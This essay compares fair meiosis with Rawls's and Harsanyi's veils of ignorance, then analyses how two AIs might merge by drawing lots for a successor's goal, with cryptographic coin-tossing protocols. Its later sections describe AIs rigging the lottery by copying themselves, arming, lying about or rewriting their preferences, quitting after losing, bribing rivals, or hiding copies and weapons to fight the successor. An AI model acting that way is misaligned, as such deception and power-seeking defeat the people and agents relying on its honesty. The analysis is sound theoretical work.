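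There is some reason to think separate tosses are simpler. A male's cells go through meiosis separately, and each makes two sperm with A and two with a. For all his sperm to carry the same allele, his cells would have to communicate to coordinate their choice of chromosome, which ordinary meiosis does not require, or his body would have to discard half of the sperm. The tosses are not always independent, even in ordinary meiosis. If no driver interferes, a fission yeast cell makes four spores, two with each allele, so if all four survive, each allele is certain to leave two copies. The lottery is still symmetric, so the alleles' interests remain aligned.

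Separate tosses also reduce the role of luck. If an organism leaves ten successful gametes, the chance that none carries A is about 1 in 1,000 with a separate toss for each gamete and 1 in 2 with a single toss for all ten. This matters most for a new mutation present in a single copy. If the number of successful gametes varies at random around an average of two (a Poisson distribution), using a single toss doubles the variance in the number of copies a new allele leaves. A slightly beneficial mutation would then be about half as likely to become established.

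This would slow adaptation in the population, but it doesn't explain why selection within a population would favour separate tosses. An allele that made an organism use one coin would leave as many copies on average as one that made it use many. Selection could favour separate tosses if variety among siblings were useful, for example because a disease that killed one would spare another. With one coin for every chromosome pair and no differences from crossing over, all of a mother's eggs would be genetically identical.

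A single coin would seem better in one respect. Haig and Bergstrom (1995), in *Multiple Mating, Sperm Competition, and Meiotic Drive*, note that a male's sperm compete with each other as well as with other males' sperm. They argue that selection favours genes that suppress this rivalry in the male, and that this may be why the father's genes, rather than those in each sperm, mostly control how sperm work. If all of a male's sperm carried the same allele at a locus, a sperm killer like SD would gain nothing there, because it would have no rivals. But a driver that could bias the single toss would win every gamete at once.

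The timing of the toss might be more important. Okasha evaluates each lottery before the draw, when both alleles have the same prospects. If a single toss early in life decided which allele went into every gamete, the losing allele would be in a body that could no longer pass it on. It could reach the next generation only through relatives that carried copies of it, so selection would favour any allele that made the body help those relatives after losing. With a separate toss for each gamete, both alleles still have an even chance of getting into the next one. This argument assumes that an allele's effects can depend on the result of the toss, and nobody can test the argument without an organism that uses a single toss.

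Equal odds may not be necessary either. Martens (2013), in *Randomization and the alignment of biological interests*, argues that alignment depends on whether the members of a group can control the outcome. Suppose that A gets into two thirds of the gametes and neither allele can change this. If the organism produces twelve gametes instead of nine, A goes from six copies to eight and the other allele, a, goes from three to four, so both gain. The conflict in Okasha's earlier example arose because the driver could raise its own share.

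Martens adds that a biased lottery aligns interests only "under the right conditions". One condition is presumably that the bias must not depend on the allele itself, because A could then spread while harming the organism. Favouring whichever copy came from the mother would avoid this problem, since an allele comes from mothers about as often as from fathers.

### Ridley's veil

The biologist Mark Ridley had already compared meiosis with Rawls's veil in *Mendel's Demon* (2000), but he thought recombination was the better parallel. Recombination can separate alleles on the same chromosome, which hinders drivers that depend on two genes.

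Okasha objects that recombination has no counterpart in Harsanyi's argument. Harsanyi's observer is a single person who doesn't know which member of society he will be, and uncertainty about what the other members are like doesn't affect his choice. Okasha also thinks Ridley confuses how meiosis stays fair with what fairness achieves. Recombination helps keep meiosis fair, while the alleles' common interest comes from the even chance at each locus.

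The first objection is stronger against Harsanyi's version than against Rawls's. Rawls imagines people who have to agree on principles, and according to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, his veil hides other people's circumstances as well as one's own. People who don't know who their natural allies are can't easily form a faction, which is close to Ridley's point about genes. The second objection is harder to answer. The single-gene *wtf* killers of fission yeast can bias transmission no matter how much recombination there is. Conversely, if transmission were fair at every locus, the alleles' interests would coincide even without recombination.

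### Redrawing electoral districts at random

Ågren, Haig and McCoy (2022), in *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering*, reverse the comparison and use meiosis as a model for elections. Gerrymandering is drawing electoral districts to favour a party or politician. In their example, a state has 50 precincts and five seats, and 60% of voters support the purple party and 40% the green. Depending on how the districts are drawn, purple can win three seats, all five or only two.

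Ågren and colleagues propose that an algorithm redraw the districts at random for every election. In Texas, it would scatter 36 points across the state according to population density, then draw a district of equal population around each. This would prevent politicians from choosing boundaries that suit them. It would also break up long associations between politicians and particular groups of voters, much as crossing over breaks up combinations of genes. They predict that politicians would support policies with wider appeal if they couldn't tell who their future voters would be. They acknowledge that representatives would have less reason to commit themselves to one area, that local campaigners would have to keep building new relationships, and that voters might find the changes confusing.

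Unlike fair meiosis, random boundaries don't fix a party's expected share of the seats. If purple had 60% of the vote in every precinct, it would win all five seats however the algorithm drew the districts. The proposal takes control of the boundaries away from politicians without giving the parties equal or proportional odds, so it is closer to Martens's idea than to Okasha's.

The biological side of the comparison is also weaker than the paper suggests. The suppressors found in North Carolina are a better-supported explanation for why SD is rare in fruit flies than crossing over, which Ågren and colleagues say may be the reason. The inversions on most SD chromosomes largely prevent crossing over.

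### Where the analogy stops

People behind Rawls's veil start out ignorant of their own positions and then choose rules, but in meiosis the rule of fair transmission is itself the veil. Genes don't choose rules, but if alleles A and a could choose one before fair meiosis was in place, each would do best with a rule biased towards itself, so neither would choose fairness.

Some animals come closer to Harsanyi's observer because they act without knowing who will benefit. Banded mongooses in a group give birth at the same time and cannot tell whose pups are whose. In an experiment described in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, researchers gave extra food to half of the pregnant females in each group. After the births, the fed females gave extra care to the unfed mothers' pups rather than their own. Those pups caught up in size and survived to adulthood as often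 as the others. The likely explanation is that adults who don't know which pups are their own help the smallest.

Ignorance can make animals more or less cooperative. *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* gives many examples in which it makes them more cooperative, but *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* shows that the effect of not knowing who one's relatives are depends on how the best level of help changes with relatedness. Ignorance increases cooperation on average if that level rises quickly at first and then levels off, but reduces it if the level rises more and more steeply.

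Meiosis also became fair through evolution rather than agreement, at least in part because selection favored genes at other loci that suppress drivers. Genes at those loci are not behind the veil at the driver's locus. They gain nothing by stopping a driver that takes every gamete without harming any organism, and such a driver leaves the organism's total output, which is Okasha's measure of its interest, unchanged. Someone who valued fairness for its own sake would still object on behalf of the allele that lost.

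## Two AIs that draw lots for a goal

Unlike genes in meiosis, two AI systems could agree on the rules of a lottery before holding it. The idea grew out of two posts on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The earlier one, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), compares AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each lacks information about the other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have to keep managers and staff working towards the company's aims.

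Dai thought that AIs could merge without this last problem. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. They would only need to check once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed utility function. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge into one. Two months later he described a case in which two AIs would refuse such a merger.

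### Paperclips and staples

In the example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if a war devastates them or if each converts half of the universe.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, and that it would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and a 91% chance with staples. It will always pursue staples, because their expected utility is 0.91 and that of paperclips is 0.90. If the paperclip AI knows these figures in advance, it will refuse to merge, because it prefers even a small chance of winning a war to a successor that never pursues paperclips.

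Different weights don't solve the problem. At one exact ratio of weights the two goals tie, but a successor that is indifferent between them has no reason to give each AI a fair chance. If paperclips get slightly more weight than that, the successor pursues only paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to merge.

The two AIs need an arrangement that gives each some chance of success. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to both of its prizes. If it values paperclips at a and staples at b, a lottery with a probability r of yielding paperclips and otherwise staples is worth ra + (1 − r)b, which lies between a and b. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged AI were irrational, and that standard decision theory, designed for individuals, may not suit agents that represent groups.

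### Tossing the coin first

When Dai repeated the example on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed a solution. Both AIs hand over their power, someone tosses a coin that both trust, and the successor gets only the winner's utility function.

The lottery can have uneven odds. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 20% chance of success and the staple AI 50%, with a 30% chance that both fail. Assume also the successor is certain to achieve whichever goal it gets. If r is the chance that the lottery selects paperclips, the paperclip AI gains when r is above 20%. The staple AI gains when 1 − r is above 50%, so r must be below 50%. Both AIs therefore gain from any r between 20% and 50%.

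This range is 30 percentage points wide, which is the chance that a war would ruin both AIs. If they split those points equally, each gets 15 points more than its chance of winning a war, and the lottery's odds are 35% for paperclips and 65% for staples. Dai wrote that each AI should insist on a chance close to 50%. That would be right for equally strong AIs whose war would rarely ruin both, but a weaker AI should accept less.

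The range of odds that both AIs would accept shrinks if the successor might fail. Let r be the chance of drawing the paperclip goal, and suppose the successor has an 80% chance of success with either goal. The paperclip AI has a 20% chance of winning the war, so it needs 0.8r to be at least 0.2, which means r must be at least 25%. The staple AI has a 50% chance, so it needs 0.8(1 − r) to be at least 0.5, which means r can be at most 37.5%. If the successor's chance of success is below 70%, no odds would satisfy both AIs, because their chances of winning the war add up to 70%.

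This arithmetic sets the limits of a deal but doesn't determine the odds within them. A threat can move the limits. Suppose the paperclip AI acquires a weapon that would reduce the staple AI's chance in a war from 50% to 30% without improving its own. The staple AI should now accept any r up to 70%, and splitting the gain equally gives the paperclip AI 45% instead of 35%. Another LessWrong commenter considers the difference between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem.

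### Why the successor is an ordinary maximiser

The successor in this scheme receives a single utility function after the toss and maximises it like any other agent, so it never has to prefer a lottery to its prizes. The original AIs are also ordinary maximisers. The paperclip AI values guaranteed paperclips at 1, a lottery with a 35% chance of paperclips at 0.35, war at 0.2 and guaranteed staples at 0, so it accepts the lottery to avoid war.

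Each AI vetoes the other's goal, and the lottery is the option that neither vetoes. Only the pair, considered as one agent, seems to prefer the lottery to both certain outcomes, and the vetoes explain the choice without assuming that the pair has preferences of its own.

If the AIs built the successor before tossing the coin, gave it both utility functions and asked it to do the toss, it would need a reason to toss rather than pursue the easier goal, and a reason to obey the result. A successor built after the toss would not value the losing goal.

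A summed utility function can still be better for both AIs if they merge before they know which goal will be easier. Suppose the successor has a 90% chance of achieving the easier goal and a 70% chance of achieving the harder one, and each goal is equally likely to be the easier one. A successor that maximises the sum will always pursue the easier goal, which gives each AI a 45% chance of getting what it wants. If a coin toss picks the goal regardless of difficulty, the successor's average chance of success is 80%, so each AI's chance is 40%. But once the AIs learn that staples are easier, the paperclip AI's chance under the sum falls to zero, while a coin toss would give it 35%.

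The sum therefore works only while the AIs don't know something that will decide between them, much like Harsanyi's observer. If they have no such uncertainty left, tossing a coin creates it.

### Drawing the weights

In a more general proposal, also from a LessWrong comment, the two AIs bargain over a probability distribution of weights on their goals, then draw one set for the successor to use. The coin toss is a special case of this. In the example, the successor would give all the weight to paperclips with probability 35% and all of it to staples with probability 65%.

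Whether the AIs need a draw depends on the shape of their Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that can't improve for one of them without getting worse for the other. Suppose they are dividing a resource, the first gets a share x, and each AI's utility equals its share. Every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so the frontier is a straight line. If the successor gives weight w to the first AI and 1 − w to the second, it maximises

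wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

This is largest at x = 1 if w is above one half, and at x = 0 if w is below it. When w is exactly one half, every division is equally good. So no weight makes the successor choose, for example, a 35:65 division over all others. But a draw that gives the first AI all the weight 35% of the time gives the AIs expected utilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

Now suppose that each AI's utility is the square root of its share, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The successor maximises

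w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x),

and the best division is

x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Equal weights produce an even split, and a weight of 0.6 gives the first AI about 69% of the resource. The frontier is now curved, and every point on it corresponds to a different weight. The AIs can agree on a point and build a successor with the corresponding weights, without drawing lots.

The commenter described the draw as a way to break ties. If lotteries are among the options, every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the AIs' expected utilities. Along a flat stretch of the frontier, one set of weights rates all the points equally, and the draw selects among them with the agreed odds. In Dai's example, weights that rate paperclips and staples equally would give every lottery between them the same rating, so the draw doesn't require the successor to prefer a worse option. But a small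 change in the successor's estimate of how hard either goal is would break the tie, so the AIs can't rely on an indifferent successor to share fairly.

### When sharing beats a lottery

With square-root utilities, an even split gives each AI a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71. A fair toss for the whole resource gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Each would be as well off with a guaranteed quarter of the resource, since √0.25 is 0.5, so the toss wastes the equivalent of half the resource.

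The table shows each AI's expected utility from three ways of dividing a resource when both AIs have the same kind of utility function. In the last column, a separate fair coin toss decides which AI gets each hundredth of the resource.

| Utility of a share x | Even split | One toss for everything | 100 separate tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
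| 1 if x is at least 60%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A single toss is better if large shares are disproportionately valuable, as with x² or Dai's threshold. Separate tosses would be almost useless in his example, because each AI would usually get about half of the universe. About 94% of the time, neither would reach 60%.

The goals are indivisible because the two thresholds add up to more than 100%. If each AI needed only half of the universe, an even split would satisfy both. A compromise is also possible if only one AI has a threshold. The staple AI could take the 60% it needs and leave 40% to an AI whose utility is the square root of its share. The staple AI would then be certain to succeed, and the other AI would have a utility of 0.63.

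A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum expected realistic agents to have preferences complicated enough to make the frontier curved, so that most mergers would need no coin flip. This is plausible for agents with many different aims, since each can give up what matters little to it for what matters more. But it is a guess about what future AIs will want, and an AI that values every additional unit of a resource equally would be an exception.

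### Merging AIs that disagree about the facts

Dai gave a second example, in which the AIs' beliefs conflict instead of their goals. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ.

If they stay separate, each tries its guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%. Trying either guess would then be worth only 1.35, so the merged AI would try neither. Both original AIs consider this a mistake, so they refuse to merge.

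The AIs could avoid the lottery by building a successor that tries both guesses and gives the contents to whichever AI was right. Each AI would then expect 2.7 by its own beliefs, the same as without the merger.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* explains a theorem by Andrew Critch that gives a general rule for such cases. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for members with different beliefs acts as though each member had a starting weight that rises or falls with the accuracy of that member's predictions. Suppose the AIs start with equal weights and the first AI's guess opens the safe. The first AI had given that outcome a 90% probability and the second at most 10%, so the first AI's weight rises to at least 90%.

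Weights that change like this make a tie between goals even less stable. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* notes that small changes in weight often have no effect, but at certain points they change the whole strategy. The weights that produce a tie in the paperclip example are at such a point. If the two AIs also had different beliefs, the first observation that favoured one AI's predictions could commit the successor entirely to that AI's goal.

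### Fair chances and the independence axiom

The rule that no lottery is better than both of its prizes follows from the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for consistent preferences. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery between C and A to a lottery between C and B with the same odds. Both lotteries offer the same chance of C, so C should not affect the choice.

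In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of the independence axiom for society as a whole. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. If society is indifferent about which of them gets it, the axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

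Harsanyi's defenders can reply that "the second person lost a fair draw" and "nobody considered the second person" are different outcomes. If society values them differently, it can prefer the toss without violating the axiom. But if we can always redescribe outcomes this way, the axiom rules out very little. The coin-toss merger avoids this dispute because each AI accepts the lottery for the sake of its own goal and doesn't have to value fairness.

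The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further than Diamond and rejects the independence axiom for rational agents in general. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, considered as one agent. Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. The chance of California changes their choice from Boston to Atlanta, which the axiom forbids.

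Garrabrant's rule is to calculate each member's expected utility first and then take the geometric average, which for two people is the square root of the product. Suppose Alice's utilities are 2 for Atlanta and 1 for either Boston or California, while Bob's are 1 for Atlanta, 3 for Boston and 10 for California. Without California, the products are 2 for Atlanta and 3 for Boston, so the rule selects Boston. If there is an 80% chance of California, choosing Atlanta for the remaining 20% gives Alice 1.2 and Bob 8.2, a product of 9.84, while choosing Boston gives them 1 and 8.6, a product of 8.6. The rule now selects Atlanta, which Alice prefers, because Bob already has a good chance of getting California.

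A critic could try to exploit the couple. Once they learn that Bob did not get the job, the critic offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, since they prefer Boston when California isn't available. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they are still following the policy they chose when California was possible, and Bob has already had his chance.

Commenters objected that the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could get his preferred city every time and compensate Alice if the job fell through. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but his example assumes that they can't. Another commenter proposed giving the couple a utility function that depends on whether Bob received an offer. This restores the axiom in the same way as the reply to Diamond, and has the same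 drawback.

An agent following Garrabrant's rule would choose a lottery in Dai's example. If either paperclips or staples were certain, one AI would have no chance of getting its goal, so the geometric average of the two AIs' chances would be zero. A fair toss would give an average of 0.5. But if the agent applied the rule again after the toss, the losing AI's chance would be zero and the agent would want another toss. To avoid this, it has to judge the result by the chances before the toss, as the couple do. In the coin-toss merger, the successor doesn't need this commitment because it never had the losing goal.

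### Ngo's doubts about weighted sums

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, criticises the idea that merged agents should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. Their merged agent either gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or is indifferent to how the cake is divided, in which case a tiny incentive can sway it either way. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between the first two options, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

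The toss also gives one side priority indefinitely. Ngo thinks this is risky because the parties can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face, and nothing in its utility function protects the loser's interests. He would rather they agreed on a decision procedure in which honesty is each side's best strategy, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. They could also vote, or take responsibility for different kinds of decision.

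One reply is that Alice should welcome the indifferent agent if her utility is proportional to cake. If the agent gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and each is equally likely to be cheaper, Alice gets everything half the time. Because the agent makes more cake than it would by ignoring costs, she gets more on average than she would from an ordinary even split. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but answered that such a deal rewards lying about costs, that whoever learns they will get no cake has a reason to defect, and that outsiders could influence who gets the cake by selling more cheaply to one side.

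A second reply is that if a merger's expected results are not on the Pareto frontier, both parties could do better with a different merger. Every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, so the parties should end up with an agent that maximises such a sum, using a coin toss to choose between options where the frontier is flat. Ngo replied that they may have no safe way to build this agent. In a marriage, one spouse could avoid inconsistent choices by making every decision and giving proper weight to the other's interests. But the other spouse might not trust the first to stay fair, and might prefer to keep some power even if this is less efficient. He compared this with countries that accept the inefficiency of democratic competition.

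The strength of this objection depends on what the AIs can build and verify. If the loser of a toss keeps its assets, Ngo's concern about defection applies fully. If both AIs have already transferred everything to a successor that reliably pursues the goal it was given, the loser has no resources left to fight with. In reply to Ngo, Dai cited an idea he credits to Tim Freeman, in which the two AIs jointly monitor the construction of a new one before handing over their resources. Ngo answered that this helps only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If the AIs are neural networks whose goals nobody can read, neither side can easily check what it is agreeing to.

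## How a goal lottery could be rigged, and what would keep it fair

In the coin-toss merger, two AIs agree on odds, draw lots and hand everything to a successor with the winner's goal. An AI that wanted more than its share could manipulate the odds beforehand, tamper with the draw, or break the deal after losing.

### Setting the odds

If every AI gets one ticket, an AI can improve its goal's odds by copying itself. With one paperclip AI and one staple AI, each goal has a 50% chance. If the paperclip AI makes eight copies of itself, paperclips get nine of the ten tickets. The staple AI can do the same, which makes the odds even again and wastes the resources both spent on copying. Online lotteries have a similar weakness. Chung, Chan and colleagues note in *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols* that new identities are often easy to create, so a single user may control many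 of the participants.

Tickets could follow power instead, since copies that share the same resources add no power. But then it pays to arm, as the staple AI found when its rival's new weapon reduced its odds. Suppose each AI starts with one unit of resources, spends part of it on arms and leaves the rest to the successor. An AI's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and the winner values the successor in proportion to the resources left. If the AIs spend a and b, the one that spends a expects

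a/(a + b) × (2 − a − b).

With a = b = 1/2, neither AI can do better by changing its own spending. The odds are even, but the AIs have spent one of their original two units preparing for a war they avoid, leaving one, so each expects 1/2. If they had agreed on even odds and bought no arms, each would have expected 1.

A LessWrong commenter argued that rational AIs would skip the arms race, work out who would win a war and set the lottery's odds to match. This is difficult if an AI's advantage is a secret weapon, because revealing the weapon may make it useless. The commenter suggested that the rival could first make a binding promise to grant better odds if an inspection confirmed the advantage. Another commenter replied that even mentioning a hidden advantage reveals some information. The political scientist James Fearon identified private information and the inability to make binding promises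 as the main reasons rational states fight wars that a deal could have prevented. Both problems could also affect AIs.

If the odds depend on the preferences each AI states, an AI can gain by lying. In the earlier example, war gives the paperclip AI a 20% chance of success and the staple AI 50%, with a 30% chance that both fail, and splitting the gain from peace evenly gives odds of 35:65. Suppose the staple AI claims that it would be half satisfied if the war ruined both sides. War would then seem to be worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 to it, so it would seem to need at least a 65% chance in the lottery. Splitting the remaining gain evenly would give it 72.5%, up from the 65% it would get by telling the truth.

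If the paperclip AI tells the same lie, it appears to need at least 35%, and 35:65 is the only split both seem willing to accept. If either exaggerates further, no split seems acceptable to both, and they may fight a war that both wanted to avoid.

Fixed odds remove this incentive. The successor pursues an AI's stated goal only if that AI wins, so an AI that misstates its goal gains nothing and risks a successor that pursues the wrong one. But the AIs still need some basis for the odds. They could use their numbers or resources from before anyone had thought of a lottery, although an AI that expected such a rule could prepare for it.

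### Tossing a coin by telephone

The draw is easy if both AIs trust the same coin. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how two people can hold a toss without a coin they both trust. Its example is a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss for the car, but Bob won't accept a toss that only Alice can see.

It doesn't help if each simply names 0 or 1 and a match counts as heads. As Ribeiro explains in *A first look at cryptography beyond encryption*, whoever speaks second can choose the result. Blum's solution is to have Alice commit herself to a number before Bob guesses, without letting him see it:

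1. Bob picks two large prime numbers, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice their product, n.
2. Alice picks a number x at random, squares it, divides by n and sends Bob the remainder.
3. Four numbers below n would have given this remainder. Two of them have a Jacobi symbol of +1 and two have −1. (The Jacobi symbol is a value that anyone can quickly calculate from x and n.) Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number.
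4. Alice reveals x. Bob checks that it gives the remainder she sent, and calculates its symbol. The toss is heads if he guessed correctly and tails if he didn't.

With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If Alice picks 10, she sends 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77. Squaring 67, 32 or 45 gives the same remainder. The symbol is +1 for 10 and 67, and −1 for 32 and 45. Bob knows the primes, so he can find all four numbers, but he can't tell which one she picked.

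If Bob guesses +1, Alice might want to claim that she picked 32. Anyone who knows both 10 and 32 can work out Bob's primes, because the difference between 10 and 32 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Alice can therefore change her answer only if she can factor n, which is easy for 77 but not for the product of two large primes. Blum used 80-digit primes, whose product no computer of the time could factor. Computers have since factored numbers that long, so a toss today would need larger primes. Two AIs would need a problem that neither could solve, and each would have to judge the other's abilities correctly.

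Bob could cheat by choosing primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. All four numbers would then have the same symbol, and he could calculate that symbol. Alice therefore tests n first. Bob sends her 80 squares, she replies with 80 random signs, and for each square he has to produce a root whose symbol has the sign she asked for. If he chose n to cheat in this way, it has a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing.

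Cryptographers call Alice's message in step 2 a commitment. Ribeiro says that it must not reveal her choice and must prevent her from changing it later. Commitments also work for uneven odds. One AI could commit to a number from 0 to 99, and the other could then announce its own. The first AI would then reveal its number, and they would add the two and keep the last two digits. If at least one AI chose at random, all hundred results are equally likely, so letting results below 35 select paperclips would give that goal a 35% chance.

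### What happens if the loser hangs up

Alice knows the result as soon as Bob guesses, while Bob has to wait for her to reveal x. If she dislikes the result, she can hang up and blame the telephone. Suppose they then start again. Alice wins the first toss half the time, and when she loses it she has another even chance, so her overall chance is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

An AI that should have a 35% chance of winning could raise it to about 58% if it can demand one redraw after losing. With unlimited redraws, it is certain to win eventually.

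In Blum's remedy, Alice and Bob sign their messages, and if one of them stops, the other can take the messages to court and have a judge enforce completion. AIs may have no court with power over them. A simpler rule is that anyone who quits, or fails to reveal the committed number, loses the toss, so Alice has nothing to gain by hanging up.

The rule matters because Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties cannot toss a coin in a way that neither can bias. In his setting, a party must settle on a result even if the other stops responding. Suppose a protocol has r rounds, each with one message each way, and that two honest parties always agree on the result. Then at least one party can shift the probability of the other's result away from 50% by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds, and getting it below a tenth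 of a percentage point takes at least 125 rounds.

Cleve's proof tracks each party's fallback, the result it would settle on if the other quit at that moment. The two fallbacks are independent before the parties exchange any messages and always match by the end, so the exchange must make them more alike at some point. A cheat can exploit this by following the protocol honestly up to a chosen round, working out its own fallback, and then quitting either at once or one round later, depending on that fallback. Cleve lists 4r + 1 strategies, nearly all of this kind, and shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them must reach that bound. The cheat needs no special computing power, so better cryptography can't prevent this.

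Cleve's theorem counts a shift in either direction, including one that hurts the cheat. If quitting means losing, an AI can raise its rival's chance of winning from 50% to 100% by quitting. This shift is much larger than Cleve's minimum, but an AI that wants to win has no reason to cause it. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) calls a toss strongly fair if nobody can bias it, and weakly fair if nobody can bias it in their own favour. Cleve ruled out strong fairness for two parties, but Blum's toss is weakly fair when quitting counts as losing, which is enough for two AIs that each want to win.

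The forfeit rule also requires everyone to know who quit. Chung, Guo and colleagues assume that honest messages always arrive on time and that everybody can see who failed to send one. Without this assumption, an AI could win by cutting its rival's connection.

### More than two AIs

A group can have a strongly fair toss if most of its members are honest. In one method, each member splits its secret number into pieces and distributes them so that any majority, but no minority, can reconstruct the number. If a member quits, the others reconstruct its number and finish the toss. Cleve extended his theorem to show that a strongly fair toss can't be guaranteed when half of the members cheat together.

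An honest majority is hard to guarantee if an AI can copy itself, so Chung, Guo and colleagues asked how much fairness is possible when all but one of the parties may be cheating together. In their model, a fair coin decides between two outcomes, and everyone knows which outcome each party prefers. If at least two parties favour each outcome, every protocol lets some coalition harm an honest party, and every protocol lets some coalition increase its members' total payoff, even if quitting is the only way to cheat. The forfeit rule is no longer enough, because a party may quit to help others in its coalition.

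If only one party disagrees with the rest, a protocol can prevent coalitions from increasing their total payoff, but it can't protect every honest party from a coalition willing to do more than quit.

Chung, Guo and colleagues did find a weaker guarantee that is always possible, that no coalition can make all its members better off by cheating. One supporter of each outcome plays Blum's toss on behalf of everyone else. A coalition whose members all want paperclips can control only one of the two players, so it gains nothing by cheating. If a coalition has members on both sides, cheating can't benefit all of them. But ten AIs that want paperclips could still bribe the player for staples to lose, because their combined gain would be larger than that player's loss.

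Even this guarantee can fail when preferences are secret. Suppose AIs 1 and 2 want staples and AI 3 wants paperclips, and the rule picks the two lowest-numbered AIs that state different preferences. If AI 1 claims to want paperclips, it plays against AI 2 and quits, so AI 2 wins and both get staples without AI 3 taking part. Chung, Guo and colleagues prove that no other protocol solves this problem for three or more parties that can lie.

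The results are better if each party wants only its own victory, as it would if every AI had a different goal. Chung, Chan and colleagues describe a knockout tournament in which pairs of parties play Blum's toss and the winners meet in the next round. With eight AIs, each has to win three tosses, so each has a 1 in 8 chance. The other seven can't reduce an honest AI's chance by cheating together, because it plays its own tosses and an opponent who quits only helps it. Their combined chance therefore can't rise above 7 in 8. The tournament is fair to every entrant, but it doesn't stop an AI from entering copies of itself, and if all seven are copies of one AI, that AI has a 7 in 8 chance.

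*Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) allows parties to value the possible outcomes in any way. It gives protocols that prevent majority coalitions from profiting, including one that measures a coalition by its share of the total payoffs at stake instead of its number of members. The 2018 impossibility results still apply to coalitions of all but one party.

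### Making the loser keep the deal

Ngo warned that the loser of a draw has a reason to break the agreement, so the AIs have to give up their resources before they know who has won.

Tim Freeman proposed a way to do this, which Dai calls secure joint construction. AI A proves to AI B that it runs a certain program by letting B help monitor the building of a replacement that runs it. Then A shuts down and gives the replacement all its resources. B doesn't have to trust A's claims about its old code, because B saw which program went into the replacement.

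Two AIs holding a goal lottery could replace themselves with one new machine, programmed to wait for the result and then adopt the winner's goal. The machine would have no goal before the draw, so it would have no reason to interfere.

Human organisations already have trouble proving that a program matches its published code. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders broke into a company's build server, the machine that turns source code into a working program. They added their own code to updates for network management software, which many companies and government bodies then installed. The source code had not changed, so investigators found the addition only by examining the build machines. *Attestable builds* proposes compiling software inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove which code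 they ran. If merging AIs used this method, both would have to trust the hardware.

The old AIs could build the successor together and still hold something back. If the paperclip AI hid a copy of itself or a store of weapons beforehand, it could take part in the lottery honestly, lose, and then fight the successor. Searching for hidden copies could be harder than monitoring a factory.

### Goals that nobody can read

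Joint construction doesn't solve Ngo's problem that nobody can read a neural network's goals from its code. This is a serious problem if the successor is meant to pursue a blend of both goals, because each side has to check that its own goal is included. In a goal lottery, the loser doesn't need to read the winner's goal, because it gets nothing whatever that goal is. The winner can install a copy of its own network as the successor without having to state its goal explicitly. But the AIs still need to know something about each other's goals if the odds depend on preferences, or if one fears that the other's goal is much worse than indifference to its own.

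Ngo's other objection applies even when goals are readable. An AI that lies about its preferences to get a better deal might then change itself to make the lie true. For instance, the staple AI could alter its utility function so that it really would be half satisfied with mutual ruin. However closely B inspected the staple AI, it would find no lie, and the staple AI would get its 72.5%. If both AIs altered themselves slightly more than this, they would truly prefer war to any lottery.

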